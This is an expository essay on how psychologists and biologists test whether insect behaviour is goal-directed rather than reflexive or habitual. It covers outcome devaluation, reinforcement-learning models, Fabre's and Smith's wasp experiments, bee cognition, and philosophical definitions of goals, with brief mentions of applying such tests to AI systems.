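# Behavioural tests of goal-directedness in insects, and whether they can be used on AI systems

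## What separates a reflex, a habit and a goal-directed action

A goal-directed action is one that an agent performs because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently values. Reflexes and habits can look the same from outside, and psychologists who study animal learning have spent most of a century working out how to tell them apart. Their best-known experiments used rats pressing levers for food. Researchers later adapted the designs for people, and a smaller number have used them, or others with the same purpose, on insects (bees, ants, fruit flies and beetle larvae). A few have tried such tests on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A program can also reach a useful result repeatedly without holding any record of what the result is or what it is worth.

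The experiments test how behaviour is controlled, meaning which information inside the animal determines its next movement. This is a separate question from whether the animal is conscious, since an insect might choose its actions by their expected results and feel nothing, or feel a good deal and act entirely by reflex.

### Six ways to produce one movement

If a beetle larva crawls to a fork and turns left, where there is food, at least six mechanisms could have produced the movement.

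A reflex is a fixed, untrained response to a stimulus. For example, when sugar solution touches a bee's antennae, the bee sticks out its proboscis, the long mouthpart it drinks with. A reflex chain is a series of reflexes in which the result of each one triggers the next, with no stored aim. The example usually proposed is a digger wasp stocking its burrow with prey.

An animal learns a Pavlovian response from the pairing of a cue with an outcome, not from the effects of responding. If a bee repeatedly smells an odour just before receiving sugar, it will come to extend its proboscis at the odour alone. During training, the sugar arrives whether or not the bee responds to the odour.

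A habit forms when a response repeatedly brings a reward. A cue then triggers the response, whatever the outcome is currently worth. If a larva has found apple on the left many times and keeps turning left after apple has come to repel it, it is acting from habit. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) lists flies among the animals in which researchers have looked for habits, though most of the evidence comes from rodents.

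Perceptual feedback, the biological form of what engineers call feedback control, is guidance by what the animal senses at each moment. A fly heading for a dark post turns by an amount that depends on how far the post lies from straight ahead:

turn = −k × angle to the post

Here k is a positive constant, and the minus sign means that each turn reduces the angle. An engineer would call "angle = 0" the fly's goal, but this is a weaker sense of "goal" than the one meant here, because nothing in the formula represents what use the post is to the fly or what reaching it would lead to.

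A goal-directed action does depend on those things. One insect candidate is the mealworm, a beetle larva. In *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024) trained mealworms to turn one way for apple and then put them off apple. None of these six is a type of animal. A single bee may use all of them in an afternoon, and practice can move an action from one to another.

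### The instrumental criterion and the goal criterion

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson published *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, which set the standard that most later experimenters try to meet. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates that nobody should explain an animal's action by its intentions without experimental evidence. The evidence must show that the action rests on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result, and that the two combine rationally. "Belief" here means only information about what the action causes, and "desire" means only information about what the result is worth.

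Dissegna and colleagues give the names now in use for the two criteria for goal-directed action. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on knowledge that it causes the outcome, and the goal criterion requires it to depend on the outcome's current value to the agent. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) say roughly that subjects performing a goal-directed action do so because they think it leads to something they want at the moment of choosing.

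The goal criterion is not enough on its own because Pavlovian responses can also meet it. Smith and Graybiel note that these responses tend to change directly with the value of the reward, and generally persist when they have no useful effect on it. Spoiling the sugar makes a bee less likely to extend its proboscis to the odour paired with it, even if the bee has never learned what extending its proboscis achieves.

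A test of the instrumental criterion therefore has to change what the response does. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes how Hershberger did this with hungry chicks in a "looking glass" world. The food bowl moved away at twice the chick's speed when the chick ran towards it, and came closer at twice the chick's speed when the chick ran away. A chick that understood this would run away from the bowl to get the food, but the chicks kept approaching and reached it about 30% of the time.

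The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought this result was compatible with a belief that approaching brings food, since 30% might be often enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon. A small visual stimulus had always come before food, and the bird pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pecking died away because the stimulus had stopped predicting food. But once the bird stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon repeated this cycle twice in 40 trials. The 30% explanation does not fit this pattern, because the pecking was revived by food that arrived when the bird had *not* pecked. One bird is a small sample, but the same reasoning applies to any animal that behaves this way.

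Habits show why the instrumental criterion is not enough on its own. The larva's left turn became a habit because turning left did bring apple, so a real causal link produced the response. An animal could even keep track of that link and still go on producing an outcome it no longer valued. The second criterion is needed to rule out such cases, because it requires the outcome's current value to affect the behaviour.

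### Where outcome devaluation came from

The standard test of the goal criterion began with lever-pressing rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food without requiring a press. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the unearned food in the other. When the rats could press the lever again but no longer received any food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the unearned food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

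In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a reward unattractive away from the trained task, then tests whether the animal stops performing the trained action. Experimenters most easily go wrong by failing to keep the devaluation separate from the task. Lai and colleagues trained bees to extend the proboscis to an odour, then gave them fructose followed by quinine, which made them ill. The bees afterwards responded less to both fructose and the odour. Dissegna and colleagues do not count this as devaluation, because the bees had suffered the bad result by making the same response that was being tested.

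*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes one of the later, better-controlled versions of the test. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sucrose, then eats its fill of one of them. When it is then offered the lever and chain together, without rewards, it cuts back on the action that used to earn the food it has just eaten. Each rat serves as its own control, because tiredness alone would reduce both actions.

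The value of an outcome can also go up. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution when they did not need salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for sodium pressed more than those that had worked for water, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. They had evidently learned something about the salt before they needed it. A general suppression of behaviour could not produce this increase.

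### Stored and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn to choose rewarding actions, makes the distinction between habit and goal-directed action precise. Suppose a larva learns a Y-shaped maze in which the left arm holds apple with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1. The larva values apple at 1 and an empty arm at 0.

One way to choose is to keep a running score for each turn and correct it after every visit:

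new Q(left) = old Q(left) + a × (reward − old Q(left))

Q is the stored value of the action, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After enough visits, Q(left) settles around 0.9 and Q(right) around 0.1, so the larva goes left. Any other food of equal worth would produce the same 0.9, so the value doesn't record that the food was apple.

The alternative is to store what each turn leads to and work out the value at the moment of choice:

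V(left) = P(apple given left) × W(apple)

P is the probability and W is the current value of apple. Before the experimenter changes anything, V(left) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(right) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two larvae go left equally often, so watching them, however long, would not show which calculation each one used.

The experimenter now spoils apple in a separate dish, reducing its worth to −1. The larva makes no left turns in the dish, so the correction rule doesn't update Q(left), which stays at 0.9. The computed value changes immediately to V(left) = 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, compared with −0.1 for the right. On its first choice back in the maze, a larva using stored values goes left, while one using computed values avoids the left arm.

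The first choice after devaluation is the most informative, because a learner that relies on stored values can also change its behaviour later. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* makes this point against the common practice of equating stored values with habit. It notes that such a learner can readjust after devaluation, only more slowly and from fresh experience. With a learning rate of 0.2, if the left arm still contained the spoiled apple, three visits that each ended in apple would take Q(left) from 0.9 to 0.52, then 0.22, then −0.03, which is below the score for the right arm. A plain stored-value learner would then look goal-directed. Experimenters therefore test in extinction, meaning without reward, so that the animal cannot learn the new value during the test. Q(left) still falls when both arms are empty, but it takes ten visits to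 drop below 0.1. A cautious experimenter therefore relies on the early trials and treats a later decline as weak evidence of goal-directedness.

Daw, Niv and Dayan set out the general theory in 2005 in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They describe stored values as "cached" and computed ones as the result of a "tree search", in which the animal chains together short predictions, such as that pressing the lever delivers food and that entering the food tray then obtains it. Other work calls the two model-free and model-based. Cached values take little computation to use but are slow to change. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, but each extra step of looking ahead adds error. They propose that the brain relies on whichever system is more certain of its estimate, which would explain why moderately trained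 rats stop pressing for food that has been made unappealing, while heavily trained rats often carry on.

How much training it takes to form a habit depends on the task. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews work in which rats whose lever produced food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. In the ordinary procedure, where the lever is available for long stretches, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit. Predictability seems to matter, since the rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet but stayed goal-directed when only half the tones did. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies to an action after a particular course of training, and an insect that fails the test after long practice may have passed it earlier.

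Stored values also complicate the usual test of the instrumental criterion, contingency degradation. Here the experimenter delivers the reward whether or not the animal performs the action, and looks for a decline. In the maze this would mean apple in both arms with probability 0.9. Going left then has no advantage:

advantage of left = (0.9 − 0.9) × 1 = 0

Under contingency degradation, a larva that computes values will lose its preference once it has learned the new probabilities. A larva with stored values may lose it too, because each apple it finds in the right arm raises Q(right). Smith and Graybiel treat insensitivity to both contingency degradation and devaluation as the mark of a habit, so a larva with stored values would not quite fit. Contingency degradation is good at detecting Pavlovian responses, which should persist as long as the cue still comes before food, but devaluation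 is needed to detect stored values because contingency degradation is much less good at it.

### Why a test has to interfere

Psychologists learned early that an animal's success at a task does not show what produces its behaviour. In the first half of the twentieth century, Edward Tolman and the stimulus-response theorists agreed that rats in a maze made fewer errors with practice, but disagreed about why. Tolman thought the rats built a map, while his opponents thought that situations became linked to movements. Heyes and Dickinson also point out that, to the extent that evolution has fitted an animal to its surroundings, its behaviour will look rational in natural conditions even if no belief or desire lies behind it. Only a test that departs from those conditions can distinguish the explanations.

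Experimental interventions can also give misleading results. A rat trained to work for sucrose while hungry may go on working at the same rate when thirsty. This does not show that it is indifferent to the value of the food because, as Heyes and Dickinson acknowledge, the rat adjusts only if it has already tasted the foods while thirsty. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result for hunger, in which rats pressed harder for a novel food only after eating it while hungry. In the notation above, W(apple) does not update automatically, and an animal with an out-of-date W will fail a test of the goal criterion even if its behaviour is goal-directed. This is one reason to trust a pass more than a failure. *Hierarchical Action Control* likewise warns that habits are difficult to demonstrate.

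Dolan and Dayan explain that researchers moved from mazes to levers partly because an animal finding its way may use special machinery for geometry, or may simply approach an attractive place as a Pavlovian response. Most insect experiments involve moving through space, so they have the same problem. Changing the starting point helps a little. In the rat version, an animal learns to enter a cross-shaped maze from the south and turn right, into the east arm. When it starts from the north instead, it turns left if it is heading for the place and right if it is repeating the movement. A left turn rules out a fixed movement, but the rat could still be indifferent to what the food there is worth.

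The table compares the mechanisms across five interventions. "Change" means that the behaviour alters when the experimenter intervenes, and "at first" means before the animal has relearned the response from new rewards. A goal-directed animal carries on when the target is hidden, but changes its behaviour in the other four cases. An animal could also carry on by path integration, a running sum of its own movements that gives the direction and distance back to the start. No single column is safe evidence of goal-directed action, so the judgement has to rest on the pattern across several columns.

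| Mechanism | Spoil the outcome elsewhere | Break the link between action and outcome | Block the usual route | Hide the target | Reverse the action's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex or reflex chain | No change | No change | No change: repeats or stalls at the blocked step | Change: stops, if the target was the trigger | No change |
| Habit | No change at first | No change, or a slow decline | No change at first: repeats the trained movement | No change while the trained cue remains | No change at first |
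| Pavlovian response | Change: the cue attracts less | No change while the cue still predicts the reward | No change: keeps pushing towards the cue | Change only if the target was itself the cue | No lasting change: the response fades and returns |
| Perceptual feedback | No change | No change | Change, if a way round keeps the target in view | Change: steering fails | No useful change: each correction adds to the error |
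| Goal-directed action | Change at once, if the animal has learned the new value | Change: declines once the animal learns that the action makes no difference | Change: switches to another action known to bring the outcome | No change, if the animal remembers where the target is | Change: learns the opposite action and keeps to it |

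## Three views of what an insect is doing

Researchers who agree on how a reflex chain differs from a goal-directed action can still disagree about which one an insect is performing. Some think that simple routines account for nearly everything insects do. Others think that at least some insects, most likely bees, represent outcomes and act to get them. A third, more philosophical group holds that goal-directedness is a pattern in behaviour, or a useful way of describing behaviour, and that the mechanism behind the pattern doesn't much matter.

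### Simple routines suffice

The most famous evidence for simple routines comes from a digger wasp. A female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it in a burrow, where her young will eat it. When she gets home with a cricket, she puts it down at the entrance, goes inside, comes back up and drags it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was underground. She fetched it back to the entrance and went down again without it. Fabre repeated this forty times with a single wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

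In experiments of this kind, the researcher interrupts a sequence of behaviour and watches where the animal resumes. If the sequence is a reflex chain, the stimuli present after the interruption determine the next step, so the animal resumes from whichever step they trigger, even if that step is now pointless. If the animal is working towards a result and remembers what it has done, it should do only what remains. Fabre's wasp had inspected the burrow moments earlier, so it only needed to pull in the cricket. A stored aim would explain why wasps normally stock their burrows so competently, but a reflex chain explains both that and the forty repeated inspections.

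*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the wasp became famous. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described the experiment in a 1963 book on the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about the wasp repeatedly over thirty years, most prominently in *Elbow Room* (1984), where he used it to express the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

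An Australian mud wasp provides better evidence for simple routines than the cricket does. The wasp, an unidentified species of *Paralastor*, digs a nest hole and builds a mud funnel over it. The funnel has a stem about 3 cm high that curves over and ends in a downward-facing bell, with an inside so smooth that parasitic wasps fall out when they try to enter. In 1963 the biologist William Thorpe suggested that nest-building wasps compare the growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one, which would be a kind of goal. Smith (1978), in *An investigation of the mechanisms underlying nest construction in the mud wasp*, looked for manipulations that would show whether the wasps need such an image.

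Smith first broke the nearly complete funnels of 12 wasps back to earlier stages. All 12 rebuilt them, one of them seven times. Either purpose or a reflex chain could explain this, because a broken stem presents the wasp with the same stimulus that triggered stem-building the first time. Raising the ground was a more informative test. When Smith heaped soil around four unfinished stems, leaving only a few millimetres showing, the wasps kept building until the stems stood at their usual height above the new surface. He then did the same to four funnels whose builders had already started on the curve. A wasp with an image of the finished funnel should have raised the funnel to make room for the bell. All four carried on as though the ground had not moved, and the bell hit the soil before they could finish it.

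The height of the stem apparently matters only until the curve begins, and from then on the wasp responds to the curve. Smith tilted three funnels whose curves were already complete, and their builders extended the curve until the opening was back at about 20 degrees to the horizontal before starting on the bell. He also took four wasps that had barely begun building and gave each a nearly finished funnel from another nest. Three continued from the later stage. The fourth, finding its entrance half blocked by the new funnel, destroyed the funnel and sealed the nest. Wasps can therefore skip or repeat stages depending on what is in front of them, so the routine isn't a fixed series of movements. Smith tested only three or four wasps per manipulation, but he knew of only one nesting site, and in each of the soil and tilting tests all the wasps did the same thing.

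Smith also made holes in the necks of four almost finished funnels, and all four wasps eventually started a second funnel on top of the first, over the hole. They had examined the damage several times before building, and one waited 20 hours, which suggests that the hole didn't simply trigger funnel-building. Smith's explanation is that they couldn't reach the hole to repair it. A wasp patches a funnel from the inside while gripping the rim with its hind legs, and these holes were too far from the rim. Wasps with less complete funnels plugged similar holes with a few pellets of mud. So did a wasp with an unusually narrow funnel, which braced its legs against the walls. This is a capability confound, meaning that a failed test may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

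One problem with Fabre's experiment is that most people have retold only half of it. As Keijzer points out, Fabre also tried the trick at a second, distant colony. After a few rounds, some sooner than others, the wasps there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Wasps at another site repeated their routine every time. Fabre called the repeaters the majority, without saying why, and his general view was that instinct works perfectly in nature but can't cope with anything else. Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book also describes an American wasp that did pull her prey in, but Wooldridge omitted this.

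Keijzer collected what later observers found when they tried the test on other digger wasps:

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times; in another colony, wasps broke out after a few rounds |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Broke out after four, four and seven repeats on three different days |
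| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before breaking out |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 broke out; 5 gave up looking for the prey; 4 did not finish for other reasons |

These results rule out an unbreakable loop, but they are also weak evidence that a wasp ever sees through the trick. Suppose that each of Brockmann's wasps had the same fixed chance, p, of skipping the visit on each round. Leaving aside the nine that gave up or stopped for other reasons, 12 of 22 wasps lasted all 15 rounds:

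(1 − p)^15 = 12/22, so p ≈ 0.04

At that rate, a wasp would have about a one in five chance of repeating the routine forty times in a row (0.96^40 ≈ 0.2), so Fabre's most stubborn wasp may have been capable of breaking out. A wasp that did break out may have understood nothing, since an occasional random lapse in the routine would be enough. Individual wasps probably differ more than this calculation allows, as the Peckhams' wasp did much better than most of Brockmann's, which were the same species.

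The repeated visit may also be useful. Some digger wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. A wasp that stops making the visit has to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner also watched wasps on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide away without an experimenter moving them. His wasp number 91 failed six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and slowed its slide with her legs while she turned. This was a single observation, but the wasp reached the same result by a different method, which a strict reflex chain shouldn't allow.

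The people who have studied wasps closely report both fixed and variable behaviour, but Keijzer does not infer that wasps reason. He thinks the story survives because it suits people who want to set human minds apart from insects as well as people who want to reduce both to mechanism. He also suspects that we stop seeing an animal as an agent once we see somebody else control it completely.

The modern case for simple routines doesn't depend on the wasp. Barbara Webb, who builds robots at the University of Edinburgh to test theories of insect behaviour, asked in *Cognition in insects* (2012) whether insects know where they are or only know what to do. She argues that researchers must rule out sensorimotor shortcuts, in which a sensory signal drives movement more or less directly, before inferring that an animal simulates anything internally.

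*The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019) gives the female cricket as an example of how good these shortcuts can be. To find a mate, she has to pick out the song of her own species and move towards it, and the same mechanism does both. Her ears are on her front legs, and the length of the tube connecting them makes her hearing most directional at the frequency of the right song. The neurons on each side fire at different times depending on the direction of the sound. A single neuron can compare the two sides and steer her, and because the comparison depends on the rhythm of the chirps, it also serves to recognise the song. A robot built on these principles needs nothing that one would naturally call a representation of a male cricket.

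Webb and her colleagues nearly overlooked a simple rule that homing ants apparently use to combine two cues. They moved ants to places where path integration, the ant's running sum of its own movements, indicated a different direction home from remembered scenery. The ants chose a direction between the two. The weight they gave each cue changed with the length of the outward trip, as it should under Bayesian statistics for an animal that knows how uncertain its running sum has become. The researchers then made some ants run around in a small area before release, which adds uncertainty without changing the straight-line distance home. These ants chose the same direction as the others, so the ants were apparently using distance from home as a stand-in for uncertainty. Webb adds that few of the equivalent experiments on people had checked for such a stand-in.

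*What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects short answers to its title question, and Webb's can serve as a set of criteria. She would reserve the word "cognition" for cases such as an animal acting towards a goal it can't currently perceive. This excludes a cricket following a male's song, because the song stands in for the male, and an animal avoiding an odour it has learned to associate with a shock. She is finally convinced by evidence that the animal uses a model to predict what its actions will lead to, and so adjusts quickly when the world or its own goals change. In reinforcement learning, this is called "tree search".

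Webb thinks that insects do more than react. When she and a colleague gave a sound-seeking robot the stabilising reflex that many animals have, each turn towards the sound made the scene appear to rotate, and the reflex turned the robot back. The robot could avoid this by predicting what its own turn will look like and cancelling the reflex. Insects seem to do something similar. Dragonflies, for example, move their heads with effectively no delay to compensate for their own flight and for the motion of prey flying at constant speed. But predicting how a turn will look over the next fraction of a second is much simpler than predicting that the turn leads to food and that the food is worth having.

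A robot controller called reaCog shows what the larger achievement would require. It builds on Walknet, which produces insect-like walking from local reactions in each leg. According to *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems*, when the controller runs into a problem, a switch redirects the motor commands from the legs to an internal model of the body, which predicts the sensory consequences of the movement. This lets the robot try out a movement before making it. According to *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking*, adding a body model to solve problems most probably goes beyond what insects can do.

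### Some insects act for outcomes

Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa, who study honeybees, are more hopeful about insects. In *Dimensions of Cognition in an Insect, the Honeybee* (2006), they say that planning and decision making require an animal to retrieve a memory that lets it compare two or more possible outcomes before it moves. They think it is reasonable to ask whether honeybees do this, and that most of the experiments that seem to show they don't could not have shown whether they do.

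They criticise the "toolbox" model, in which an insect finds its way with a handful of separate routines. Many of the supporting experiments trained bees along a single route, or made them fly through small boxes and tunnels. Bees trained on one route will naturally rely on their memory of it. Bees without such training can get home from release points several hundred metres away on all sides of the hive, which is about the range they explore on their first flights. Much of the other evidence comes from ants, which travel tens of metres rather than kilometres and measure distance differently from bees. Researchers have long disputed whether bees have something like a map. Dhein (2023) quotes verdicts on the cognitive map that range from an assumption that "should be abandoned" to one of the most important findings in recent neuroscience.

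Menzel and Giurfa also object to the argument from parsimony, that a small brain probably uses the simplest method. Nobody knows which method is simplest for a brain, and a single spatial memory that combines many experiences might need less machinery than a collection of separate routines. This objection seems right, but it isn't evidence for a single memory, so both sides have to rely on experiments.

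Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London, is probably the best-known defender of insect minds. In *What is cognition?*, he says that cognition involves "offline processing", meaning brain activity beyond registering current sensory input, and that it lets an animal combine information from separate events. He credits even fruit flies with prediction and intentionality. He also accepts much of Webb's caution. Bees can solve some counting and spatial tasks by scanning the patterns in a set order, without understanding the concept the experimenter had in mind. Chittka therefore wants researchers to analyse how an animal solves a task, not just whether it does. *Social learning in insects* calls for the same analysis in studies of bees that copy one another.

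Chittka often argues that animals seek out information rather than wait for stimuli. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, which he co-wrote, describes brains as constantly probing their surroundings to find out how behaviour relates to its outcome. If insects do this, they are collecting the information they would need to meet the instrumental criterion, which concerns what their actions cause. Researchers would still need to show that insects use this information when they choose.

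Perry, Barron and Chittka (2017), in *The frontiers of insect cognition*, review the evidence that insects do more than associate a cue with a reward. In one experiment, honeybees chose between two visual patterns, with sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a mistake, or left without choosing. They left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and their accuracy on the hard trials improved when leaving was an option. When monkeys and other vertebrates behave like this, some researchers say the animals know when they are unsure. Perry and colleagues leave open whether association could explain the bees' behaviour. It probably could, since a bee that has often met quinine on similar-looking patterns may have learned a low value for them, which would make it leave.

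They also mention wasps that look after several hidden nests at once and remember what they have left in each. Baerends studied this in *Ammophila adriaansei*, the same species that he could get to repeat one step up to 20 times in the cricket test. A female visits each nest without prey before deciding how much more to bring. Baerends gave the wasps plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside, and found that one inspection affected how many the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. So the same wasp can repeat one step uselessly and adjust another to something she saw the day before. A reflex chain that responds only to what is in front of the animal cannot explain this, although a remembered stimulus could still be triggering a fixed response after a long delay.

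Bumblebees also show evidence of flexibility. *Contrasting styles in cognition and behaviour in bumblebees and honeybees* (Sherry and Strang, 2015) describes how Chittka taught a single bumblebee which way to turn in a T-shaped maze, then reversed the rewarded side 11 times, with 100 trials after each reversal. The bee did badly at first, but by the eighth reversal it made only one mistake in the first eight trials. A simple learner that stores one value for each turn has to unlearn the old value every time, so it shouldn't keep getting faster. The bee had evidently learned something about the reversals themselves. It may have learned only the rule "repeat the rewarded turn, and switch when the reward stops", which doesn't require a model of the maze. Honeybees in similar experiments generally got worse with repeated reversals, so a result from one kind of bee may not apply to other bees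 or other insects.

The better-known bumblebee experiments are those in which bees pull strings and roll balls to get sugar. Olli Loukola of the University of Oulu, who studies how bumblebees solve such problems, said in Nautilus' *Bumblebees Have Chimp-Like Problem-Solving Abilities Despite Tiny Brains* that researchers have mostly studied spontaneous problem-solving with objects in vertebrates, and that "insects may belong in that conversation too." Chittka and Heinze's November 2026 Perspective in *Science* is on the same side of the debate.

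### Goal-directedness as a pattern or a description

Some philosophers think that persistence, like that of a wasp fetching the same cricket forty times, is a large part of what "goal-directed" means. They try to define the term by a system's behaviour, so that it can apply to a wasp, a person or a guided missile without anyone examining their inner workings.

Richard Braithwaite proposed a definition of this kind in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He used "variancy" to mean the set of all surroundings in which a system's behaviour, from a given starting state, would lead to a particular end. He called the behaviour "plastic" if this set has more than one member, so that the system can reach the end by different routes in different circumstances. The mud wasps' behaviour is plastic in this sense because they rebuilt their funnels from several stages of damage.

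Plasticity alone is too broad a criterion, because a marble in a bowl has it too. The marble rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if pushed. Ernest Nagel, who developed the idea in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later lectures, excluded the marble by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. The marble fails this requirement because its position on the side of the bowl determines the force that brings it back. A bee blown off course by wind needs a control system to steer back, and that system could have responded differently or failed to respond.

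The biologist Daniel McShea also defines goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, but he puts much of the explanation outside the organism. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012) he argues that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field, which guides it wherever it is. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the gradient of dissolved chemicals around it. Such an organism doesn't need a picture of where it is going, because the gradient can correct it at every point.

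Dennett focuses on the person predicting a system rather than on the system itself. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. They could instead predict its behaviour from its physics or from its design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. If the intentional stance gives reliable predictions over a wide range of cases, then on Dennett's account the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

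The philosopher behind this generous standard also did much to spread the story of the mindless wasp. The two are consistent, because under this standard whether the wasp counts as an agent depends on what one is trying to predict. Someone who treats her as a rational agent will predict that she takes the cricket straight in once she has checked the burrow. She usually doesn't, at least for the first few rounds, so a prediction based on the design of her routine does better. But the intentional stance works well for predicting whether she will get the cricket into the burrow on an ordinary day.

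Bacteria are the hard case for all these accounts. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a new, random direction. It senses whether the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising by comparing the present with the recent past, roughly as follows:

change = average over the last second − average over the three seconds before

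When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs towards the source last longer than its runs away. Enzymes slowly add and remove small chemical tags on its receptors, and these tags serve as its memory of the past few seconds. Although the cell never steers, it tends to drift towards the source from wherever it starts, and does so again if someone moves it, so it is persistent and plastic. It also meets Nagel's requirement, because the proteins that link concentration to tumbling could have had the opposite effect, as they do when the chemical is a repellent.

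One response is to accept that words like "intention" can apply even to a bacterium. *Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics* does so after describing how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds. When the slug has swallowed part of a strip of seaweed that is attached to something, it has to push the strip out again. A simple motor network manages this without representing that the strip is attached. The paper uses the terms "expectations" and "intentions" for the network, as long as the network is described by how its activity changes over time, and it identifies similar operations in bacteria. Webb notes that some people call a bacterium's switch to tumbling "decision making", but she would rather keep such words for a smaller set of cases.

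The two criteria for goal-directed action explain what her smaller set leaves out. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards sugars that it can't use as food. The movement depends on whether the chemical fits a receptor, not on its current worth to the cell. Some bacteria do respond to changes in their own energy supply, but even they have not learned what a particular movement leads to. By the standard that Heyes and Dickinson set for rats, the bacterium's movement is feedback rather than goal-directed action.

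Someone who defines goals by persistence can reply that Heyes and Dickinson were describing one demanding kind of goal-directedness, and that bacteria have another. This is partly a disagreement about a word. But a bacterium, a mud wasp and a hungry rat all satisfy the broad definition, so an experimenter who wants to know how they differ needs more than that definition. Sherry and Strang warn against treating an account of what behaviour is for as an account of what causes it: "Functional outcomes cannot make behaviour happen." Tumbling less brings a bacterium to food, which explains why this response evolved, but the cell tumbles less because of the state of its receptors.

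### Where the views part

**Sensitivity to outcome value.** Outcome devaluation is the clearest way to distinguish simple routines from action for an outcome. Persistence and plasticity don't predict how an insect will do on this test, because an animal can keep pursuing something it no longer has any use for. On whether insects know what their actions cause, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* finds no convincing evidence that they build internal models of cause and effect, but it predates the newest bumblebee work.

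**Aiming at an unseen place.** Webb's criterion that the animal can't perceive its goal excludes most steering by sight, sound or smell. Desert ants seem to meet it. An ant can't detect its nest, a hole in the ground, from more than a few centimetres away, yet it keeps track of the direction and distance home. Webb says that keeping track of an object in this way is arguably a hallmark of representation. However, an ant could do this with a running sum of its past movements, which doesn't predict the result of any future movement. It could therefore pass this test and still lack the kind of model that Webb asks for.

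Wasp number 91 found a new way to hold her caterpillar, but only after six failures, so she may have found it by trial and error. A new solution that works on the first attempt is better evidence of goal-directedness, provided that the animal has not already learned the parts of the solution elsewhere and that no attractive cue leads it through the steps. Chittka counts spontaneous solutions to problems with objects as cognition. Someone who favours routines as the explanation will want to see the animal's whole training history and film of its movements.

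**Whether behaviour alone can decide.** Richard Byrne, another contributor to *What is cognition?*, thinks that no "silver bullet" test will ever show whether a behaviour is cognitive. He compares the question to asking whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics, since he sees cognition and learning theory as two ways of studying the same behaviour. Thomas Suddendorf points out that one behaviour can come from several processes, since a person may pass a test by understanding it, by guessing or by cheating. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further, arguing that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness in AI agents.

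Byrne is persuasive about the broad word "cognition", but his argument has less force against narrower questions. An animal that relies on stored values should make a different first choice after devaluation from one that computes values, and an experimenter can check which choice it makes. Heyes, who also contributed, says that anyone who claims an animal is reasoning should state exactly what it is supposed to know, and why reasoning is a more likely explanation than some other process. She adds that a rook dropping stones into water to raise a floating worm is no more likely to be reasoning than a rat pressing a lever for food. Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, want to break abilities such as planning into basic operations that insects and people may share, and to look for the cells and molecules that carry them out.

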